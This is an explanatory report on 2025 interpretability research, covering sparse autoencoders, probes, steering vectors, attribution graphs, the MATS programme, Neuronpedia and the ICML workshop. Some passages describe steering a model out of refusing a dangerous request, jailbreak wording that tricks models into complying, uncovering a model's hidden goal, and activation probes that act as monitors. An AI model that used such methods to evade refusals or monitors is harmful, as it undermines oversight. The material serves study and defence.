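# Interpretability workshops, training programmes and shared tools in 2025

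## What interpretability research does, and why its usefulness was in question

Interpretability research explains the behaviour of AI models, often by studying their internals. Developers design the training process for a large language model, but that process sets the model's billions of numerical weights, and in most cases nobody can say how those weights produce a given answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that explains behaviour through a network's weights and activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. In 2025 researchers in the field met at two workshops, and at both they argued about what the work was useful for.

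The field's usefulness was in question partly because of how its own researchers defined understanding. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, defines understanding a network's decisions as knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach some other practical goal with it. By that definition, an explanation that doesn't help anyone predict the network's behaviour or reach another practical goal also falls short as an explanation.

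### The main tools

Suppose a user asks a chat model how to make a poisonous gas from bleach and ammonia, and the model refuses. A researcher wants to know what inside the model led to the refusal.

The model splits the request into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has its own list of numbers, called activations. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, each list has 2,304 numbers. A single number rarely has one clear meaning because individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for directions, which are weighted combinations of all the numbers.

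A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. To build a probe for refusal, a researcher collects requests that the model refuses and requests that it answers, records the activations *h* at one layer, and fits weights *w* so that *h · w* is high for the first group and low for the second. The probe can then flag a likely refusal before the model starts writing. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

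A steering vector is a direction added to or subtracted from a model's activations to change its behaviour. The simplest way to compute one, difference-in-means, is to subtract the average activations over the answered requests from the average over the refused ones. While the model writes, the researcher replaces each activation *h* with *h* + α*w*, where *w* is the steering vector and α sets the strength. A positive α should make the model refuse harmless requests, and a negative one should make it answer the question about bleach. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* uses refusal as an example of a testable claim about internals. If a single direction controls refusal, removing that direction should disable it.

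Unlike both of these methods, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need the researcher to name a property in advance. It is a separate network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many, in the hope that each feature has a readable meaning. An encoder turns the activations *x* into a long list of feature values *z*, and a decoder turns *z* back into an approximation *x̂*. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² while keeping most of *z* at zero, usually through a penalty or a fixed limit on the number of active features. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B, with between 80 and 320 active on a typical token.

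Because nobody can read that many features by hand, a language model usually proposes a label for each one based on the texts that activate it most. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) includes the labels "Can't answer" and "Dangers of Bleach and Ammonia". A researcher studying the refusal would list the active features and might well find these two.

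An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that led a model to one output and how they influenced each other. For the refusal, it might have an arrow from the words "bleach" and "ammonia" to the danger feature, another from that feature to "Can't answer", and a third from there to the first word of the reply. Researchers check the graph by intervening, for example by suppressing the danger feature to see whether the refusal goes away. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used this approach on a model writing a rhyming couplet. They found that a feature for "rabbit", the word that ended the second line, was already active at the end of the first, and they confirmed by intervening that the model had planned the rhyme.

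### Workshops and the reach of the research

Large machine-learning conferences such as ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and NeurIPS host workshops alongside their main programmes. A workshop is a one-day meeting on a single subject with light peer review, and most of its papers are work in progress. The first Mechanistic Interpretability workshop took place at ICML in 2024 and drew more than 140 submissions.

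Interpretability research more broadly had been growing for some years. The number of papers on interpretability and analysis at ACL and EMNLP, the leading conferences in natural language processing (NLP), rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, according to *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024). Critics complained that these papers rarely showed how to build a better model. To test that complaint, Mosbach and colleagues built a citation graph of 185,384 papers, centred on all those published at the two conferences from 2018 to 2023. They also surveyed 138 people in NLP, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability.

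A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of being cited more than a random machine-translation paper from that year, and most citations to interpretability papers came from other subfields. However, 28 of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability had no interpretability paper among the references that the Semantic Scholar database marks as highly influential. Still, about a third of the outside papers that did draw heavily on interpretability proposed new methods, which counts against the claim that the research never leads to anything practical.

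Most survey respondents thought that NLP would have progressed more slowly without interpretability findings, but few thought progress would have been impossible. People who worked on interpretability rated its effect lower than outsiders did. When Mosbach and colleagues asked what was missing, a quarter of the answers mentioned a unified, big-picture understanding. The next most frequent concerns were practical utility, improvements to models and actionability. Some respondents rejected the premise, including one who wrote, "It's cool! That's enough for me."

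This study calls the impact on NLP great, but Orgad, Barez and colleagues cite it in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* as evidence that the influence is mostly conceptual. Their paper proposes judging interpretability research by the actions it enables. The study's data are a poor guide to mechanistic interpretability, since the citation graph starts from two NLP conferences and much mechanistic work appeared at machine-learning conferences or as blog posts.

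### Comparisons with simpler methods

A more direct way to test whether a tool is useful is to compare it with a baseline, a simpler method that it should beat. For changing a model's behaviour, the obvious baselines are prompting (asking the model) and fine-tuning (training it further on examples). Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison in *AxBench* for 500 concepts, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B. They took the concepts from the published labels of existing SAE features and generated 144 training examples per concept for the methods that need them.

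In the steering test, each method had to insert a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge into answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and an answer with a single zero gets 0. This matters because strong steering tends to insert the concept but make the answer worse. In the detection test, each method had to distinguish texts with the concept from texts without it. This test used AUROC, the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it. Guessing gives 0.5.

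| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning, three variants | not tested | 0.615 to 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
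| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

SAEs did badly at both detection and steering, but much of their poor detection came from the labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and used the training examples to pick the best feature, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. That only matched a classifier that counts words, and steering did not improve. Probes showed the same gap, with near-perfect detection and almost no ability to steer. Prompting also had an advantage because developers train chat models to follow instructions. And the benchmark used cooperative instructions, so it didn't test which methods would hold up against a user trying to get round them. Resistance to such users was one reason researchers wanted alternatives to prompts.

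*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) narrowed the steering gap by replacing the automatic labels with tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts. It matched features to tags and kept the 50 best matches per forum. On several forums, these features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA, the weakest of the fine-tuning variants in *AxBench*, though prompting still did better. The LoRA score came from the original benchmark, which used other concepts. Prompting scores rose with the new, simpler labels, so LoRA might have improved too. The result suggests that *AxBench* understated what well-chosen features can do, but it does not make steering with SAEs practical, which Jørgensen and Hansen describe as "controlled damage" to the model.

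Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on a task closer to the refusal example. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, published in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma-2-9B. They counted a request as harmful even if it used a jailbreak (wording that tricks a model into complying) and the model didn't refuse it. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless disguises that were not in the training data.

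SAE probes did worse than an ordinary linear probe on the unfamiliar examples. The researchers had expected them to do well, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful features should have less room to pick up accidental patterns in the training data than one with access to every activation. The linear probe scored an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar set, while the best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features could fit it, and did nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar examples, but they were distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAEs' reconstructions lost up to 0.048 of AUROC, which shows that the reconstructions were missing some of the relevant information.

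Other groups were getting similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with baselines on 113 classification tasks, including cases with scarce data or wrong labels, and found no setting in which SAEs did better on average. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the team recalls that SAEs often looked promising at first, but the improvement disappeared when they searched harder for a good baseline. The DeepMind team cited this and other work, alongside its own, when it made SAE research a lower priority.

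Researchers disagree about how strongly the probing results count against SAEs. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued in a comment on the DeepMind post that even a perfect SAE might not have beaten the probes. Marks thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, not whether SAEs find the right ones. A co-author of the post replied that harmful intent is a concept people care about, and that a large gap means the SAEs had failed to isolate it. Marks also pointed out that a probe used only as a classifier explains nothing about the model, so a win for probes may be bad news for interpretability in general. The DeepMind team was more encouraged by the result, and expected probes to be able to monitor for unsafe behaviour with little compute.

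### Finding concepts that nobody had named

All of these tests began with a concept that the researchers had chosen. Peng and colleagues argue that this explains the poor results, because a researcher who already knows the concept can write a prompt or collect examples, and an SAE, which loses some information in reconstruction, adds little. They argue that an SAE's long list of candidate features becomes valuable when researchers don't know which concept to look for. The rhyming couplet is one of their two main examples. In the other, SAEs trained on news headlines produced hypotheses about what makes readers click, and these held up better than hypotheses from other methods. The headline study is not independent support for their argument, because Movva was also its lead author.

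The DeepMind team had a similar experience when one of the SAE features that best separated harmful requests from harmless ones turned out to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting the punctuation. Smith and colleagues cleaned the data before running the comparison, so the linear probe's near-perfect score was partly due to what the SAE had revealed. Google DeepMind later described SAEs as a powerful tool for discovery, but advised researchers who already know what they are looking for to build a dataset instead.

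Even here, simpler methods sometimes do as well. Kantamneni and colleagues found accidental patterns in datasets without using SAEs. Marks reported that plain semantic search was a good baseline in an exercise where teams had to uncover a model's hidden goal.

Another doubt is whether SAE features represent concepts the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with some parts fixed at random values, or held close to them. These scored 0.87 on how well labels describe features, against 0.90 for normal SAEs, and 0.69 against 0.72 on probing. In a second experiment, on artificial data with 3,200 known true features, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features while still reconstructing the data fairly well. A readable label is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the concept. This is less of a problem for discovery than for detection, because a researcher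 who gets an idea from a feature can test it without the SAE, as the DeepMind team did by looking for question marks in its data.

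## How MATS trained researchers and Neuronpedia gave them shared tools

People still training as researchers wrote some of the papers behind sparse autoencoders and steering vectors. Many of them were fellows at MATS (Machine Learning Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs people new to AI safety research with experienced mentors. It has trained more than 500 researchers since late 2021. MATS counts among its fellows' work a 2023 paper by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, who used sparse autoencoders to find readable features in a language model. Nina Panickssery's paper on steering Llama 2, which won an award at ACL in 2024, also came out of the programme.

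### From application to publication

Applicants submit a general application, and some tracks and mentors then set further tests, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. Fellows spend about 12 weeks on a research project in Berkeley or London. A mentor guides each fellow's research, and a research manager helps define the project and keep it moving. MATS also provides a stipend, housing and $2,000 a week for computing. Fellows can then apply for another 6 to 12 months, and over 80% get the extension.

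Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, selects MATS applicants mostly by having them do research. For the round that opened in summer 2025, the application described in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications* was a research task of 12 to 20 hours with a written report. Nanda wanted applicants to pick a hypothesis about a model, gather evidence for and against it, and teach him something new. They did not need research experience.

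About 32 people then joined a paid, five-week exploration phase online. They spent the first three weeks part-time on small practice projects and the last two full-time on a research sprint in pairs. Nanda planned to choose about eight of them, based largely on their sprint work, to spend 12 weeks in Berkeley from January to March 2026. Participants often publish as joint first authors, and an extension of 3 to 12 months gives them time to finish their paper and sometimes write a second.

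Most people in the exploration phase don't reach the research phase. Nanda reports in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open* that five of them in the summer 2025 cohort found other MATS mentors, and that he helped eight to ten turn their sprints into papers. The median participant rated the exploration phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time.

Several other programmes train interpretability researchers:

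- The Anthropic Fellows programme has participants work on projects with mentors from the company.
- Goodfire (2025), an interpretability company, announced a full-time fellowship in San Francisco for early- and mid-career researchers and engineers.
- EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research* offers part-time projects to people with some programming experience, including one on the internals of astronomy models.
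- ARENA teaches the technical skills through a published curriculum.

### Who takes part, and what the surveys can show

MATS has grown mainly by adding mentors. Its first full-scale cohort had 31 fellows and 7 mentors (*Summer 2022*). The summer 2025 cohort had 98 fellows and 57 mentors, with the mentors chosen from 115 applicants (*Summer 2025*). MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, its largest cohort so far, which would lower the number of fellows per mentor from more than four in 2022 to 1.2.

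In winter 2023-24, interpretability featured in 52% of MATS scholars' presentations, and the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* lists a move away from "such a large interpretability dominance" among the planned changes. The summer 2025 cohort had five research tracks. By August 2026, MATS had seven, covering subjects such as governance, biological risk and computer security. Interpretability was one of six subjects named under the empirical track. The programme has therefore broadened, but we can't tell from this what share of fellows work on interpretability, because tracks and subjects differ in size.

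In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people, or 46%, answered. Of these, 78% were working on AI alignment, whether in a job, in an internship or independently. Alumni who had stayed in the field probably had more reason to reply. The share among all alumni surveyed could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the people who didn't answer worked on alignment, to about 90%, if all of them did. MATS now reports that 75% of alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security. This is close to the survey result, but the newer figure covers later cohorts and a wider range of work.

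Even a complete count of jobs would not show how much difference MATS made. Its applicants already want to work in the field, and it picks the ones it considers most promising, so many might have found such jobs anyway. It would be better to compare participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place. Nanda's exploration phase produces such a group every round, though they have also had some of the training.

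The survey did ask alumni to estimate the programme's effect themselves. Some 68% had published alignment research, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong, and 78% of those who answered thought that, without the programme, they would "possibly" or "probably" not have produced their publication. "Possibly" is a weak claim, and people are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise. The survey answers are more useful for comparing parts of the programme. Among respondents, 82% rated their peers as the most valuable part or a significant one, compared with 72% for mentorship.

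### Neuronpedia's turn from players to researchers

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia in summer 2023 as a public reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. It soon became a role-playing game. Players read texts that activated a neuron and proposed an explanation, which a language model scored. Lin (2025) reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and that half scored higher than GPT-4's.

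The scoring was crude, however. If a neuron responded to "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat", the explanation "the word 'cat'" often scored higher than the more accurate "cat with a color before it". Lin also had to balance what researchers needed against what players enjoyed, and eventually concluded that the game helped with only a small part of one research question.

In early 2024 Lin closed the game and turned the site into a platform for researchers. Joseph Bloom, who set the new direction, was then a MATS scholar under Nanda and had trained SAEs for GPT-2 Small. These SAEs had hundreds of thousands of features, and researchers needed somewhere to store, search and share them. *Announcing Neuronpedia* compares this to the shared databases that biologists use for genes and proteins. Bloom later became head of model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute.

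Neuronpedia released its code in March 2025, along with more than four terabytes of data. Until then, Neuronpedia's small team had to build the new functions for each collaboration with a research group. Researchers could now add functions themselves or run a private copy with their own models. Lin stopped most other development for two months to prepare the release.

### What a user does there

A user typically starts by looking up a feature. Its page has a label, the texts that activate it most, and the words it makes the model more or less likely to write next. GPT-4o mini labelled one feature of Pythia-70M, a very small model, "references to monkeys and other primates". Neuronpedia lists no score for that label, so the user should treat it as a guess.

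The next step is to test the feature on new text. In a 2024 demonstration, the top examples for one GPT-2 feature seemed to be about Star Wars. The user typed a sentence about Obi-Wan and Palpatine, and the feature activated on those names. A stricter test would also include sentences about other science fiction, to see whether the feature activates on those too.

Labels can also miss what a feature does. An automatic method labelled one Gemma feature "citation numbers" because it mainly used the words on which the feature was active, but the feature predicted that the next token would be "8". Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, describes a new method that also uses the tokens that follow. It labelled the same feature "say 8". *AxBench* showed that poor labels can make SAEs look worse at detection than they are.

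Users can also steer a model by turning features up or down, or by supplying their own steering vectors, and compare the normal output with the steered one. They can build an attribution graph by typing a prompt and waiting a few seconds. They can then group features that seem to have the same function, and steer a group to test their interpretation of the graph.

Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, demonstrates this with the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma-2-2B completes with "Austin". The graph suggests that the model first identifies Texas and then finds its capital. Suppressing the "capital" group changes the answer to "Texas". Suppressing the "Texas" group instead changes it to "Albany", the capital of New York, which suggests that the model still finds a capital, but no longer for the right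 state.

### The circuit-tracing library

The software behind these graphs came from a training project. Anthropic published its method for making attribution graphs in early 2025, but there was no public code for it. Two Anthropic Fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, wrote an open-source version called circuit-tracer, with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic as mentors. Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, built it into the site. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the release on 29 May.

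*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) explains why few people had studied circuits of features before. A researcher had to split the activations into features, find the ones that affected the output, draw the graph and intervene to check it. Many libraries helped with the first step, but only one covered the others, and it lacked an interactive way to label the graph. The library it introduces handles every step after the first. It works on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and people without their own hardware can run it on Gemma-2-2B through a free online service.

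The library uses transcoders, close relatives of SAEs that imitate a step of the model's computation. A transcoder takes the input *h* to one of the model's MLP layers, the parts that process each token separately, and predicts that layer's output *h′*:

*z* = *f*(*W*ₑₙ꜀*h* + *b*ₑₙ꜀)

*ĥ′* = *W*𝒹ₑ꜀*z* + *b*𝒹ₑ꜀

*z* is the list of feature values, *f* keeps them from going below zero, and the *W*s and *b*s are numbers learned in training. The library then fixes some parts of the model, mainly the attention patterns, at the values they took on the prompt. Attention patterns determine how much each token draws on the others. With these parts fixed, the input to each feature is a weighted sum of contributions from the prompt and from earlier features, so the library can calculate the strength of every arrow in the graph exactly. "Error" nodes stand for what the transcoders did not reproduce. Because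 a full graph is too dense to read, the library removes the nodes and arrows with little influence.

Hanna and colleagues tested the library on a version of the Dallas prompt, for which Gemma-2-2B originally gave "Austin" a probability of 44%. After they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and raised a set of California features to ten times their original value, the model gave "Sacramento" 30% and "Austin" 9%. The experiment shows that these features can control which state's capital the model names. It is weaker evidence of how much the model normally relies on them, because the changes were probably far larger than the features' normal variation. Later graphs of the same model also showed shortcuts from Dallas to Austin that didn't pass through Texas.

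To keep the arithmetic exact, the library holds attention fixed, so the graphs often miss the features that determine where the model attends. They may also miss other important steps when the error nodes are large.

Users had made almost 5,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by 13 June, two weeks after the tool's release, and over 7,000 by early August, so interest seems to have peaked early. Lin also reported a record of 100,000 requests a day to Neuronpedia's programming interface. That figure covers the whole platform, and a single script can send thousands of requests, so it is a poor measure of the number of researchers.

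### Collaboration and growth

In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research jointly published what they had learned from repeating and extending Anthropic's work. Four teams had divided up the training and testing of eleven types of transcoder, and Lin thought one team would have taken longer. The cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to all later layers, was generally the most successful, but it needs more memory and computation.

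Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that the graphs reproduced many of the original results, but they also reported limitations. Each graph explains one answer to one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Other research had found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. The attribution graphs for addition showed something like a lookup table instead, and the helix became visible only when researchers studied many related prompts together. Small models also tended to give less interesting results than Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Anthropic model in the original study.

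Neuronpedia has grown a good deal since it released its code:

| | March 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 11 | 43 |
| Data | over 4 terabytes | over 5 terabytes |

By November 2026, Neuronpedia also listed 37 releases, from groups including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba and Fudan University. One of the largest is Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs and transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models. To make it, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total. Neuronpedia hosts the demonstration. In *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) count more than 64 million features across ten models. The release came nine months after the DeepMind team made SAE research a lower priority.

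Several of the 2026 additions don't use SAEs. The Assistant Axis, from Anthropic, lets users watch a model drift away from its usual assistant persona and limit the drift. Natural language autoencoders translate activations into plain English. The Jacobian lens lists concepts that a model is using but hasn't written. In Neuronpedia's introduction to the tool, a Qwen model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and "spiders" is at the top of the list. In November, Neuronpedia returned to its original subject, individual neurons, with pages for 8.6 million of them and 1.3 million explanations from community researchers.

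### Whether newcomers end up with the same questions

Shared tools and a small number of mentors could lead many newcomers to study the same things. Neuronpedia has recommended MATS and ARENA to people who want to learn about SAEs, and it advertised Nanda's stream in the same post as the August collaboration, which Nanda co-authored. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that ARENA's teaching material will switch to the new suite. Someone could take the course, join the stream and publish a first paper using only one family of models and methods.

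The tools also make some questions much easier to study than others. More than half of Neuronpedia's releases are SAEs or transcoders. In 2025 its graph generator supported only two small models, and prompts for one of them could have at most 64 tokens, which ruled out most questions about long conversations or extended reasoning. The Dallas prompt appears in Anthropic's original study, the circuit-tracer paper, the August collaboration and Fudan University's 2026 extension of the method. Repeating an example is a good way to check new software, but it teaches researchers little about other behaviour.

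The people involved have anticipated parts of this worry. In 2024, *Announcing Neuronpedia* listed "what if SAEs suck?" among its frequently asked questions and answered that the platform would help researchers find out quickly. Neuronpedia has done some of this by hosting SAE evaluations and the concepts from *AxBench*, where SAEs did badly. It also accepts graphs that researchers have made with other software and models.

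MATS responded to the dominance of interpretability by adding tracks and planning an advisory board to help select mentors. The growing number of mentors should also reduce any one mentor's influence across the programme. This growth makes less difference for people who specifically want to do interpretability, because a prominent mentor's change of mind can still affect them greatly. Nanda, for example, became a leading advocate of pragmatic interpretability in 2025.

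Lindsey and colleagues encouraged newcomers to look beyond attribution graphs to alternatives such as probes, tracing an answer back to the training data, and observing how a model responds to well-chosen prompts. They also asked for tests of understanding whose answers researchers can check, such as giving a model secret knowledge and seeing which tools help people uncover it. Newcomers could use such tests to find out whether the most convenient tool is also the best one for the problem.

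Cheap software has made it easier for outsiders to bring their own questions to interpretability. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a project by Michael Kenney, who works in the physical sciences and machine learning. He applied a method biologists use to find recurring patterns in networks to attribution graphs from Neuronpedia. Another contributor, Zach Goldfine, was still working through the ARENA curriculum when he built a tool for repeating published interpretability experiments on other models. He used it on six open models for a draft replication of an Anthropic paper on emotion concepts.

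## The ICML 2025 workshop and the proposal to judge research by its uses

On 19 July 2025, seven researchers held a workshop called *Actionable Interpretability* at ICML in Vancouver. They wrote on its ICML page that the field's insights "have rarely influenced real-world AI development". They wanted to know how the research could improve the way people design, train and deploy models.

The Workshop on Actionable Interpretability (2025) called for papers on practical applications in areas such as hallucination, healthcare and finance, and on comparisons with other techniques, including prompting and fine-tuning. It also sought work on model designs informed by interpretability findings, benchmarks for real-world effects, and long conversations and reasoning. The organisers also invited papers that questioned "whether actionability should be a goal of interpretability research". Authors could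 submit unpublished work or present a paper that ICML had already accepted for its main programme, so the posters included finished research as well as early results.

ICML lists 89 posters for the workshop. Going by their titles, 13 were about steering and nine about sparse autoencoders; three were about both. Several applied these tools to practical problems, such as getting a model to refuse harmful requests, reducing toxic language or making a model forget part of what it had learned.

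More than a quarter of the posters had little to do with mechanistic interpretability. Some were about concept bottleneck models, which must base each prediction on a set of human-readable concepts. Others used Shapley values, which divide credit for a prediction among the inputs, or methods that search for the smallest edit to an image that would change its classification. About a dozen posters dealt with image models, five with medicine and two with recommender systems.

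The invited talks were similarly broad. Sarah Schwettmann spoke about using AI systems to investigate other AI systems, and Byron Wallace asked what interpretability could do for healthcare, "if anything". Two of the four contributed talks presented methods for deciding when to distrust or double-check a model.

### Predicting wrong answers

People who deploy a model want to know which of its answers are likely to be wrong, especially on inputs unlike those in earlier tests. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing how the model solves a task helps predict these errors.

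One of their five tasks, PriceTag, asks whether an item's price is within a range, for example whether a $5 item costs between $2 and $8. A simple algorithm compares the price with each limit and answers yes if the price passes both comparisons. Earlier research had found that a language model computes the results of both comparisons internally.

To find where the model stores one of the results, the researchers took pairs of prompts and searched for a set of directions *Q* in the activations. They wanted directions that would carry the result of the comparison, and nothing else, from one prompt to the other:

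*r*ₙₑ𝓌 = (*I* − *Q*ᵀ*Q*)*r*₁ + *Q*ᵀ*Q* *r*₂

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the activations on the first and second prompts. The first term removes the part of *r*₁ along *Q*, and the second adds the corresponding part of *r*₂. Suppose the second prompt is about a $9 item with the same limits. If *Q* stores the comparison with the upper limit, the copied part represents the price as too high, and the model's answer about the $5 item should change from yes to no. Training adjusts *Q* until the answers change as the algorithm predicts.

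The next step, counterfactual simulation, uses *Q* to judge the answer to a new prompt. The researchers copy the stored result from the new prompt into *k* familiar prompts and count how often the model then gives the answer that the algorithm predicts:

score = matching answers / *k*

A high score suggests that the model is still solving the task in its usual way, so its answer to the new prompt is probably right, while a low score suggests that it used a different method.

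Huang and colleagues compared this method with two baselines that need no knowledge of the algorithm: the model's confidence, measured by the probability it gave to the words of its answer, and a probe trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They fitted every method on familiar prompts for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then changed details that shouldn't affect the answer. The table gives the AUROC (here, the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one) for one such change per task. It shows the best version of each baseline.

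| Task and change | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, different currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Choosing the right name, different language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, different examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice questions, added distraction | 0.770 | 0.698 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction, rephrased prompt | 0.739 | 0.660 | 0.772 |

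Counterfactual simulation was best in eight of the ten unfamiliar settings, and it raised the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. A test on familiar prompts alone would not have shown this advantage. On familiar PriceTag prompts, the probe scored higher than counterfactual simulation (0.955 against 0.907), but it fell to 0.627 when the currency format changed.

The largest gains were on PriceTag and the name task, where researchers know the algorithm well. But anyone who can write down the algorithm can also calculate the right answer, so they don't need to predict whether the model got it right. The method would be more valuable for questions whose answers nobody has checked, but researchers usually know less about how models answer those. The gain was only 0.04 on the multiple-choice questions, which come from MMLU, a benchmark whose 57 subjects share little except their format.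 On the rephrased instructions, the lead over confidence was smaller than the variation between runs. The results on recalling facts are therefore the best evidence that the method could be useful in practice.

It also takes a lot of compute, since each prediction requires *k* extra runs of the model. Value probing, a version that needs less compute, trains a classifier to read the stored result and treats an uncertain reading as a sign of error. It was usually less accurate.

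### A cheap monitor for high-stakes conversations

Another contributed talk presented a much simpler tool. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to flag conversations where the model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. The probes did about as well overall as separate, medium-sized language models that read the same conversations, but used roughly a millionth of the computation because they reuse activations the main model has already computed.

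The probes performed less well when false alarms had to be rare. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest using a probe as a first filter and sending uncertain cases to a language model. This combination could do better than either monitor alone for a given budget.

The probes were trained on synthetic conversations and still worked on several datasets from other sources. However, GPT-4o labelled the test conversations, and the researchers removed those with ambiguous labels, so real conversations would probably be harder for a monitor to classify.

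### Disagreement at the workshop

The workshop ended with a panel of Fazl Barez, Naomi Saphra, Sam Marks and Kyle Lo. According to one attendee's account, someone asked how to make interpretability more interesting to researchers in other fields, who often don't consider it useful. One panellist answered half-jokingly that there was no need to convince anyone, and that people who didn't believe in scientific understanding could go and add more GPUs. The audience applauded, and then every panellist admitted that the matter was more complicated. Some attendees were apparently tired of defending their field, though applause for a joke is weak evidence of what people believe.

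Christopher Potts, one of Huang's co-authors, took the sceptics more seriously in a post published that month, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025). He treated their doubts as a call to action and urged researchers to study problems that matter instead of toy problems they hope someone else will build on. He also rejected the view that interpretability can only be analysis, because the best techniques tend to be ones that can improve models directly.

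Been Kim, who gave the opening talk, distinguished interpretability from controllability. She uses "interpretability" for helping people understand things that machines have learned and people don't know. She calls the reverse, bringing a machine's representations closer to human understanding, "controllability", and alignment is its best-known example. The attendee thought this distinction explained some of the disagreement, because many newcomers arrive through AI safety and want control, whereas older interpretability research mostly tried to help people learn something from a model.

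Both directions can lead to practical results. In one, people can control a model by steering it away from harmful answers. In the other, researchers have extracted chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

The attendee, who studies interpretable models for tabular data, complained that the discussions had neglected experts in other fields. One interpretable model had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was a correlation, and a hospital that gave these patients less care because of it could have endangered them. The attendee doubted that anyone could easily automate the medical judgement needed to notice such problems.

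This complaint applies less to the programme than to the discussions, because the last invited talk was about this problem. Wong, in *Explanations for Experts via Guarantees and Domain Knowledge*, argues that experts have avoided explanations of machine-learning models because they don't know what to do with them. He proposes explanations with mathematical guarantees, which leave less room for misreading, and benchmarks of how well explanations match experts' knowledge. Wong had worked with two experts in astronomy and three in healthcare, on projects that included labelling video of gallbladder surgery to assist surgeons during operations. The attendee pointed out that other researchers could reuse these applications but would need their own expert partners to find new ones.

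### A definition of actionability

The organisers developed the workshop's theme into *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a position paper at ICML 2026. Eleven of its twelve authors had organised the workshop, given an invited talk or sat on the panel, so the paper is best read as the organisers' case for change rather than an outside assessment. Its authors include Marius Mosbach, lead author of the citation study.

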